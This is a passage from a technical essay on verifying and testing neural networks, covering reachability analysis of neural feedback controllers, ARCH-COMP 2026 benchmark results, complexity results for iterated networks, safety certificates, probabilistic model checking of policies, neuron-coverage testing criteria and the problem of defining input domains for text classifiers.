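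## Neural controllers in a feedback loop: error and complexity that grow with each step

When a neural network steers a drone, the drone's new position becomes the network's next input, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. The AJPF proofs left such controllers out, and the ACAS Xu proofs covered only one decision at a time. To verify the feedback loop, a verifier has to track the network and the physics together over many steps, and any looseness in its bounds carries over into the next step.

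### Following a set of states

Let x be the physical state, such as the drone's position and speed, let N(x) be the action that the network chooses, and let f be the rule that gives the next state. The closed loop is

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, N(x_k))

Suppose the drone can start anywhere in a small set R_0. The reachable set after k steps, R_k, contains every state the drone could be in by then:

R_{k+1} = { f(x, N(x)) : x in R_k }

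To prove that the drone never hits a wall, a verifier has to show that none of these sets touches the wall. (It also has to cover the motion between steps, since the network usually acts at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between.)

In a single query to a network, the user specifies the set of inputs, usually as a box. In a closed loop, the user specifies only R_0, and the verifier has to compute all the later sets, which may be curved or tilted.

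One could avoid this by chaining together k copies of the network and the physics and treating the chain as one very deep network, but the number of cases can then grow exponentially with k. If a ReLU controller had only four possible activation patterns at each step, 50 steps would allow up to 4^50 sequences of patterns, or about 10^30 (own calculation). Most tools instead enclose each reachable set in a simpler shape and compute the next step from that shape.

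### How the excess compounds

Suppose the system only rotates the state by 45 degrees around a fixed point at each step. The starting set is an upright square centred on that point, with sides of length 1. Rotation doesn't change the square's size, but if the verifier can store only upright boxes, it must enclose the tilted square in a box with sides of √2, or about 1.41.

At the next step, the verifier rotates this whole box, including the corners that the real system can't reach, and encloses the result in a box with sides of 2. The side grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so after 20 steps it is 1,024, while the true set is a square with sides of 1, back where it started. With a wall 10 units from the centre, the verifier would report a possible collision after nine steps (own calculations).

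Boxes also don't record how the action depends on the state. Suppose the drone is x metres off course and the controller always corrects by −x/2, which halves the error. If x lies between −1 and 1, the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these two ranges as if they were independent gives a new error between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes a drone that is a metre too far right and moves even further right, which the controller would never cause. After 20 steps, the computed range is about 3,300 times as wide as at the start, while the true error has shrunk to about a millionth of a metre (own calculation).

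Zonotopes, one of the shapes used to bound image classifiers, solve both problems. They can tilt, so they follow the rotation exactly, and they keep track of x, so x − x/2 comes out as x/2. Errors then arise only where the network or the physics is nonlinear. But each approximated neuron can add an unknown, so a controller with 192 neurons could add 9,600 over 50 steps (own calculation). Tools therefore merge some of these unknowns, which again loses some of the connections between values.

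Curved sets need more flexible shapes. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the unknowns, and Taylor models describe the current state as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Both can fit curved sets much more tightly, but the polynomials can become very long. A polynomial of degree 5 has up to 126 terms in four variables and 6,188 in twelve (own calculation).

A verifier can also split the starting set, as with ACAS Xu. Splitting has an added benefit here, because the physics is closer to linear over each piece. But cutting each variable's range into five gives 625 pieces for four variables and about 244 million for twelve (own calculation).

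The accumulated error can stay bounded however long the run lasts. For example, if every step halves the distances between states, and the enclosure shrinks to match but adds an error of at most e each time, the accumulated error stays below 2e. A controller that draws states together can therefore be much easier to verify than one that lets them spread out.

### Twelve benchmarks at ARCH-COMP 2026

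ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its category for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physics, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. Immrax uses intervals and polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces.

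The next table gives the best result from any tool. "Refuted" means a tool found a run that violates the property. I calculated the step counts from the time limits and control intervals.

| Benchmark | State variables | Seconds | Control steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | 10 | Proved or refuted, depending on the initial climb rate |
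| Cart with a swinging weight | 4 | 5 or 20 | 10 or 20 | Proved |
| Simple car | 4 | 10 | 50 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 | 20 | One controller proved, one refuted |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 | 30 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 | Open |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 | 50 | Proved |
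| Attitude control | 6 | 3 | 30 | Proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | 20 | Refuted |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | 50 | Proved |

These are good results, but the problems are small. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no run lasts longer than 40 seconds.

On the quadrotor, the result depended heavily on the choice of method. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after the range of each of the six uncertain starting values was shrunk by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume (own calculation). On the double pendulum, CORA could not settle whether the property held for one of the two controllers, but CROWN-Reach proved it for that controller in 67 seconds with 225 pieces.

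For the pole on the cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure has to be computed through 500 steps to cover 10 seconds. It must also become very tight, because the property requires the cart's position and the pole's angle to stay within 0.001 of their targets after eight seconds. CORA verified the property after reducing each starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting set's volume (own calculation).

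No tool proved the docking property, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, for the original starting set. The controller seemed to behave well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear property. The starting set probably makes the proof harder, because it contains a state with a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so an error of 2% is enough to prevent a proof (own calculation). JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

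Training can make a controller easier to verify, as it can for an image classifier. The navigation benchmark includes one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another whose training accounted for whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

Some of the results depend on simplifications. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can often choose among three accelerations, which allows up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences over ten steps (own calculation). The tools checked only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or, in some runs, always the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so the results do not cover pilots who choose differently.

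Another simplification reversed a result. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum reaches its safe range in time when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax assumes that the network acts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the property. Even a correct proof can therefore depend on a modelling choice that seems minor. (On attitude control, the table of immrax's results lists a violation, but the text describes a proof.)

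The tools made little progress from the previous year. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a competition with the same benchmarks and hardware and one additional tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that the four returning tools settled essentially the same cases as before. The main improvement was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

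### What repetition does to the worst case

Better shapes can reduce the error, but repetition also makes the underlying problem harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each layer. The network's output becomes its next input, and all four numbers stay between 0 and 1. Such a network can represent an entire feedback loop if a ReLU network also models the physics.

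The reachability problem is to decide whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a point in another, where linear inequalities define both regions. Bournez and colleagues prove that its difficulty depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A number in unary | NP-complete |
| A number in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

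All three results hold even if both regions are boxes.

A limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks to write in unary but only ten digits in binary, where each further digit doubles the range of possible limits. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and a short binary input can specify an enormous number of steps.

NEXP is like NP, except that checking a certificate may take exponential time. No algorithm solves an NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, even if P equals NP, so the binary result is stronger than the NP-hardness results for single networks. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs.

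Networks with a single hidden layer are tractable to verify when they have few inputs, but Bournez and colleagues show that having few inputs isn't enough when the number of layers or steps can grow.

Their proof uses the network to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an unlimited tape. At each step, the head reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves one place, following a finite table of rules. The network stores the tape to the left of the head in one number, and the machine's current state and the tape to the right in another.

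Both numbers use base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Leaving out the machine's state and the rest of the tape, the symbols 1, 0, 1 become

x = 0.313 in base 4 = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network can't compute a function that jumps, but it can compute one that climbs from 0 to 1 in the gap. In simplified form, it can read the first symbol with

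s = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

For x = 55/64, this gives s = 1. The network can then delete the symbol by computing 4x − (2s + 1) = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4 and represents the remaining symbols 0, 1. To move the head to the right, it divides the number for the left tape by 4 and adds the deleted digit at the front. The network carries out one step of the machine in a fixed number of passes.

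The starting region is a problem because it also contains numbers that don't represent any tape. For x = 5/8, which is 0.22 in base 4, the formula gives s = 0.5, which isn't a symbol. Fractions caused a similar problem in the 3-SAT network. The network can't convert all the numbers in the region into valid tapes, because any continuous function from a box to the valid tapes must give the same tape for every input.

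Bournez and colleagues solve this with a warning flag. Before the network reads a digit, it checks that the digit is 1 or 3. If not, it raises the fourth number above zero, and that number can never fall again. The target region requires it to be zero, so a run that reads an invalid digit can't reach the target. (The remaining number holds intermediate results.)

A verifier that could always decide reachability could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

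This argument depends on exact arithmetic, because a single number stores a tape of unlimited length. Deleting a symbol multiplies the number by 4, so after k deletions a rounding error e can grow to 4^k × e. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for only twelve base-4 digits, so the simulation would soon break down on a real computer.

Four 32-bit numbers have at most 2^128 states, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to a real computer. Searching every state is still impractical, because at a billion states a second it would take about 10^22 years (own calculation).

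Bournez and colleagues also consider networks with up to six neurons per layer and smooth activation functions such as tanh in place of ReLU. Even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases, reachability is still NP-complete when the limit is written in unary.

However, these are worst-case results about networks built to behave like computers. These networks repeatedly multiply distances by 4, whereas a good controller usually brings nearby states closer together. Bournez and colleagues believe networks that never increase distances would avoid the NEXP and undecidable cases, but they haven't proved this.

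### Proving one step instead of all of them

For the rotating square, a much simpler proof covers any number of steps. It uses the circle through the square's four corners. Rotation maps the disc inside this circle onto itself, so a state that starts in the disc can never leave it. A set with this property is called an invariant.

A safety certificate is a function V that describes an invariant as the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0. A verifier needs to check three conditions:

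1. Every starting state satisfies V(x) ≤ 0.
2. Every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is safe.
3. If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ 0.

Together these conditions prove that the system stays safe forever, even though the last one covers only one step. This removes the need to propagate enclosures over hundreds of steps, but it requires finding V.

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) describes how researchers train neural networks as certificates. Older methods worked only for polynomial dynamics or needed a person to choose the building blocks of V. A network is more flexible, but it may violate the conditions at states outside its training data, so a verifier has to check it. If V, the controller and the model of the physics are all ReLU networks, the verifier can look for a violation the same way as for ACAS Xu.

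The check still takes a lot of computation because it must cover the whole state space, not just a small box around one state. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In their experiments, verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours.

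When a verifier finds a counterexample, developers usually add it to the training data and train V again. This tends to shrink the set where V(x) ≤ 0, and in some of the experiments the set became empty. An empty set satisfies the second and third conditions, but it is useless because it contains no state the system could start from.

Yang and colleagues counter this by rewarding V for including safe states that enter the set in one step. They also search for many counterexamples at once before using the slower verifier, and train the networks so that neighbouring states have similar activation patterns, which leaves fewer linear pieces to check. They obtained verified certificates for all nine control tasks.

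VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of this type called cersyve. According to Ladner and colleagues, its 12 networks have between two and six inputs and roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark, which has six inputs, concerns a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. It uses a Lyapunov function, whose value decreases along every run, to show that the quadrotor settles at its target. A small network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so the proof doesn't account for differences between this approximation and the real aircraft.

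CORA computed reachable sets for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, but only for five seconds and from a limited set of starting states. A certificate covers unlimited time, but the certificate benchmarks at VNN-COMP have at most six inputs.

### Putting the policy in a finite world

If the world has a manageable number of states, a verifier doesn't need to bound the network. It can model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the next state after each action. A neural policy chooses one action in every state, which reduces the process to a Markov chain that a probabilistic model checker can analyse.

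Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, automate this. Their tool runs an explicit-state search in which the network supplies the action in each state, so it adds only the states to which that action can lead. It then passes the resulting chain to the model checker Storm. Since the tool only ever runs the network on one state at a time, the network's design doesn't matter and its size affects only how long each run takes. (A language model could also be the policy, but its state would normally include all the text so far.)

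In one test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. The full model had 8,576 states, but the trained policy could reach only 252, and Storm calculated that the taxi would never run out of fuel under that policy. COOL-MC can also handle an inaccurate fuel gauge by grouping several fuel levels and allowing every action the policy would choose at any level in the group. Storm then calculates best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single value.

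The policy doesn't always avoid so many states. In another test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. Each of the three objects has two coordinates, so an n × n grid allows n^6 arrangements. On a 10 × 10 grid, that is one million, and the policy could still reach all of them. Fixing the policy reduced the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which let Storm finish on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On the full model, Storm ran out of memory.

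Building the chain took 52 minutes for this grid and 65 minutes for an 11 × 11 grid. The 12 × 12 grid, with almost three million states, was too large for the laptop. A bigger computer would help, but a 100 × 100 grid would have 10^12 arrangements (own calculation). *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a medical model with only hundreds of states. It notes that Storm could check a model this small directly, but that state explosion makes exhaustive analysis of larger models intractable.

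Exhaustive checking also requires a finite model of the physical system. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10^8 cells for four variables and 10^24 for twelve (own calculation). A proof about the cells applies to the continuous system only if the model accounts for every state inside each cell, because the network may output different actions at different points within the same cell.

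Image inputs are even harder to enumerate. COOL-MC checked two policies that receive images from simplified Atari games. In one of these games, each image has three rows of six pixels, plus one extra value. The policy could reach 159,744 states, and building the chain took 33 minutes. A black-and-white image of 84 × 84 pixels has 2^7056 possible values, or about 10^2124 (own calculation). A game produces only a tiny fraction of these, but the checker needs a model of which ones can occur and in what order, and nobody has such a model for a real-world camera.

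Generating the images from a few variables reduces the number of inputs. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle much more easily. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs within the chosen ranges, but the real camera may produce others.

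## Neuron coverage: testing parts of a network in place of proving the whole

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network that takes its input from a real camera, so developers mostly test such networks by running them on a sample of inputs and checking the answers. But the sample may leave out the inputs that matter. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software, and they measure how serious it is with a coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of a program a set of tests must exercise.

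Branch coverage, for example, counts how many outcomes of a program's if-statements the tests have triggered. Suppose a program has a branch that crashes, and the branch runs only when a 32-bit input has one particular value. A random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of finding the bug, but a coverage report would show that no test has entered the branch. The programmer could then read the condition and write a test for it.

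Safety-critical software often has to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with the decision

((a > 3) ∨ (b = 0)) ∧ (c ≠ 4)

MC/DC requires tests that show each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. Four tests can do this, although the conditions have 2^3 = 8 combinations. MC/DC therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of tests. NASA developed it, and guidance for avionics software requires it for the most critical applications.

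Code coverage criteria are useless for a neural network, because it runs the same multiplications and additions for every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and in every case the inputs executed 100% of the code. The behaviour that needs testing comes from the learned weights, so engineers wanted a criterion based on the neurons.

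### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests turn on. A neuron n counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

coverage(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here |N| is the number of neurons. (The formula in their paper has "for all x", which contradicts their text and would make coverage fall as the test set grows.)

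Their tool, DeepXplore, also looks for errors without needing anyone to label the right answers. It compares several networks that do the same task. The search starts from an input that all of them put in the same class c. The tool picks one network j at random and a neuron n that no test has turned on yet, then changes the input in small steps to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 × F_j(x)[c] + λ2 × f_n(x)

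F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the neuron's output. The first two terms push network j away from predicting class c while keeping the other networks' predictions at c, and the third pushes the neuron towards activation. When the networks predict different classes, the tool saves the input as a test. Additional rules keep the inputs realistic. In most of the image experiments, the tool could only make the whole picture lighter or darker.

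The 15 networks classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps, or steered a car. Starting from 2,000 inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, taking less than a second on average to find each one. One network correctly steered left when shown a photograph of a road but steered right, towards the guardrail, when the photograph was slightly darker.

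DeepXplore was an impressive way to find failures in 2017, but it misses errors shared by all the networks it compares. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) found inputs that caused such shared errors, and DeepXplore wrongly accepted the outputs as correct.

The contribution of neuron coverage is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the neuron term, three times each. Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14% (own calculation). The inputs found were 7% to 30% further from their starting images. Pei and colleagues count this as greater diversity, but inputs far from their starting images can still resemble each other.

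### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron has ever been on. Later criteria record more.

**k-multisection coverage** belongs to a set of criteria called DeepGauge. As *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes it, testers first record the range of each neuron's output on the training data, then divide that range into k sections. Coverage is the share of sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (number of sections reached by T) / (k × |N|)

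A related criterion, neuron boundary coverage, looks for tests that push a neuron outside its recorded range.

**Sign-sign coverage** is Sun and colleagues' adaptation of MC/DC, which they implemented in a tool called DeepCover. It applies to pairs of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next. Two inputs x and x′ cover the pair if

- sign(i, x) ≠ sign(i, x′), while every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
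- sign(j, x) ≠ sign(j, x′).

A neuron's sign is +1 if its incoming sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of pairs that are covered. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

The definition doesn't guarantee that i affects j independently, although that is what it is meant to show. In Sun and colleagues' example, i drops from 0.4 to 0, and one of its neighbours rises from 0 to 2 without changing sign. Neuron j receives 2 times the output of i minus 7 times the output of the neighbour, so its sum falls from 0.8 to −14. If i had stayed at 0.4, the sum would still have fallen to −13.2 (own calculation). The neighbour's change is enough to switch j off, yet the pair of i and j counts as covered. Ordinary MC/DC avoids this problem because a yes/no condition that keeps its truth value hasn't changed.

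**Neuron path coverage (NPC)** tries to follow a decision through the network. For each input, it picks out the neurons in each layer that were critical to the decision, which together form a path. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, explain that it then measures distances between paths and sorts these distances into buckets:

NPC(T) = (number of buckets reached by T) / (number of buckets)

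**Neural coverage (NLC)**, Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, has no list of goals. They argue that a neuron isn't an independent unit like a program statement, because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs vary continuously. NLC therefore measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread. For layer l with m neurons,

NLC_l = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

and the total is the sum over all layers. The covariance cov(i, j) is positive if two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance.

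### Hundreds of goals, 2^300 patterns

Coverage is much easier to achieve than a proof because a single test can activate several neurons. For example, Bollig's three-neuron network from the ACAS Xu section computes the larger of two inputs as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The input (2, 1) activates the first two neurons, and (0, −1) activates the first and third. These two tests reach 100% neuron coverage but produce only two of the four activation patterns that regions of inputs can have.

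Suppose a programmer forgets the ReLU in the first neuron. The network then always outputs x1. It still gives the right answers on both tests, 2 and 0, and still has full coverage. But it gives 1 for the input (1, 2), where the right answer is 2. The tests miss this error because neither has a second input larger than the first.

The gap grows quickly with network size. The following table compares the number of coverage goals with the earlier bounds on activation patterns for a network shaped like the ACAS Xu networks (own calculations).

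| What the tests have to cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 |
| Pairs of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers | 12,500 |
| Sections of neuron outputs, with k = 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Activation patterns with five inputs | At most 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Activation patterns with 50 or more inputs | At most 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 |

One test can turn on all 300 neurons, but it produces only one activation pattern, so a million tests cover at most a million patterns. Each added neuron is one more for the tests to turn on, but it can double the number of possible patterns.

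Covering every pattern wouldn't prove a property either. If both inputs of Bollig's correct network lie between 1 and 4, and we ignore ties, only two patterns are possible. The tests (2, 1) and (1, 2) cover both and give an output of 2, but they miss that the output can exceed 3.5, as it does for (4, 1). A verifier would find this, because each of its linear programs covers every input with a given pattern.

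Very few inputs may be enough for full neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming report that 25 random inputs come close to 100%, and credit this finding to Sun and colleagues' experiments. Sun and colleagues say in their introduction, without giving a number, that a few inputs from the training data are enough. Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two inputs, and continued to find errors after that.

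However, the result depends heavily on the threshold. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. At that threshold, ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons. For three digit classifiers, even the full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

Sekhon and Fleming probably state the wrong threshold for one coverage figure. They say that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of neurons in the same three classifiers with a threshold of 0, which is hard to reconcile with full coverage from two inputs. The 30.5% is exactly the average of the three results that Pei and colleagues published for a threshold of 0.75 (own calculation).

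### Coverage and robustness

A criterion that is easy to satisfy could still be useful if higher coverage correlated with fewer failures. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked each with three methods. They then made three retrained versions of each classifier, one for each method's successful attacks, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. The work took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

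They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare eight coverage measures with estimates of robustness. It is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with higher coverage is also more robust. It ranges from 1, when the two rankings agree on every pair, to −1, when they disagree on every pair.

The significant correlations between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer changes, were between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the two rankings disagree on about 65% of pairs if there are no ties (own calculation). Only one of the other measures correlated positively with robustness, and only weakly and on CIFAR-10. After retraining, networks whose new tests increased coverage more did not become more robust, and for one measure the relationship was negative.

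A tester usually has one network and wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage would find more of its errors. The comparison between networks doesn't quite answer that question. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks, so differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the quality of the tests. They also estimated robustness instead of proving it. The retraining results are more relevant to developers, who hope that adding high-coverage tests to the training data will improve the network.

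Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied the tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To two standard attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause an error, they added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer. They changed the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in total. They checked whether higher coverage was associated with more successful attacks, more natural images, and errors spread over more classes.

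| Outcome | Strong positive correlations with coverage (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Predictions spread evenly over classes | 3 | 21 |

These results are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to judge tests produced for other reasons. They may be partly explained by the fact that a search with two goals has to compromise between them, and the images that activate rarely used neurons may be strange. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that the lack of correlation they found does not mean coverage is useless.

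They also measured defects only by successful attacks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this can make coverage look better than it is. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, while natural images were sparse. It concludes that earlier tools probably found so many faults mainly because they searched for adversarial examples, rather than because they reached high coverage.

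### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues agree that the earlier criteria are weak indicators of a test set's quality, and they designed NLC to fix this. They report that NLC correlates substantially with a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) replies that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion.

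Their main objection is that adding tests can reduce NLC. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still exercises everything the smaller one did.

Yuan and colleagues avoid such decreases by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but this makes the final score depend on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, 5 and −5 are ignored and the score is 100. If 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5.

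Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for three networks on each of two datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest score on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Differences of this size could easily change the ranking of two similar test sets, but a fixed order would at least make the score repeatable.

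NLC would still have no maximum, so testers couldn't use it to decide when to stop. Layers with larger outputs would also still dominate the sum. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total every time, even though Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion that covered all layers. Reporting each layer separately would solve this, but then one test set could score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

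The two groups also disagree about how to test a criterion. Yuan and colleagues assumed that some test sets were better than others and checked whether NLC ranked them in that order. For example, they assumed that the 10,000 original test images should score higher than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. Kim and colleagues object that such changes can make a test more useful because they bring the image closer to the point where the network's answer would change.

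To show this, Yuan and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network, called mutants, and counted how many each test set exposed. The original images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46, which shows that images the network still classifies correctly can be good tests. The result doesn't fully refute the assumed order, because their altered set was a tenth of the size of the original, whereas Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set.

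Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped develop a rival criterion based on how surprising an input is compared with the training data. This doesn't discredit the critics' objections about order and decreasing scores, which anyone can check with four numbers.

### What coverage might still be good for

Defenders of coverage can use it to guide the search for new tests, compare test sets, or find untested parts of a network, even if it proves nothing.

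The evidence on whether coverage helps guide the search is mixed. In DeepXplore's own comparison, neuron coverage reduced the number of failures found, and Harel-Canada and colleagues mostly found the same in a larger study. NLC may do better. Yuan and colleagues report that searches guided by NLC found more errors, and more varied ones, and Kim and colleagues call that part of the Yuan study properly designed. They also accept that NLC could remain useful for guiding searches, apart from the problem of decreasing scores. The fairest test would run the same search for the same amount of time with and without the coverage goal, then count only distinct faults, excluding near-copies.

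Sun and colleagues' tests for ten digit classifiers reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. The method clearly finds errors, but the number found doesn't show whether covering more pairs helped to find them.

A coverage criterion used to compare test sets should at least never score a set above a larger one that contains it. Neuron, k-multisection and sign-sign coverage all meet this condition. But the condition doesn't help much when neither test set contains the other, because the one with higher coverage may still find fewer errors. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by whether they give higher scores to test sets that expose more real or deliberately inserted faults.

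Low coverage can be more informative than high coverage because it gives a developer a specific list of neurons to investigate, as when 10,000 test images leave 42% of a network's neurons below the threshold. But some of those neurons may reach the threshold on no realistic input. Pei and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of their image networks so hard to activate that they left those layers out when measuring how quickly DeepXplore reached 100% coverage. Bound propagation could help by proving that a neuron can't reach the threshold within a given range of inputs, so that testers can stop searching that range for an input that activates it.

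*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that certification procedures are more likely to adopt coverage criteria for neural networks because they resemble the established ones for software. This may well be true, but their familiarity could also make people overconfident. An engineer can usually read the condition behind an untested branch in a program and compare it with the requirements, whereas an uncovered neuron rarely has such a clear meaning and can contribute to many decisions.

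Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study which found that ordinary code coverage also correlates poorly with the ability to detect defects. A high percentage can therefore mislead testers of ordinary code too, but they at least know that an error in a line can't show up until some test runs that line.

### Applying the criteria to language models

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on text-processing networks as well as image classifiers, and the same formulas work for a language model. However, a language model runs its neurons again for every token, so a long text gives each neuron many chances to turn on. If we treat tokens as independent, a neuron that is on for one token in a hundred has about a 95% chance of turning on at least once in a 300-token text (own calculation). One prompt and its answer could therefore cover most of the neurons.

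Finer criteria would be harder to satisfy, but they require a lot of computation for wide layers. Two neighbouring layers of 10,000 neurons each have 100 million neuron pairs for sign-sign coverage, and NLC needs 100 million covariances for one such layer (own calculations).

Neuron coverage also doesn't measure the order of events, which matters a lot when a language model controls tools. An agent that backs up a folder and then deletes it might activate mostly the same neurons as one that deletes the folder and then tries to back it up.

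## Text classifiers: language has no formally defined input domain

A text classifier is a network that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as "medical question" or "anything else". To prove that it never makes a certain mistake, one must first define which texts the proof has to cover, and for most useful properties nobody can do that. This is a bigger problem than having far too many possible texts to check one by one.

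GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens from a list of 50,257. That allows 50,257^1024 texts of full length, or about 10^4814 (own calculation). This domain is finite, and it is well defined because a program can quickly check whether a string belongs to it. It is much too large to enumerate. The set of inputs to an ACAS Xu network was also too large to enumerate, but a few inequalities were enough to describe the dangerous ones.

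Suppose a law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. The property to prove is that a classifier recognises every way of asking. A user might write "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "I'm a man, what about you?" No known set of rules picks out exactly these texts. Limiting the length of the texts doesn't help much. There are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens (own calculation), and someone would still have to specify which of them express the question.

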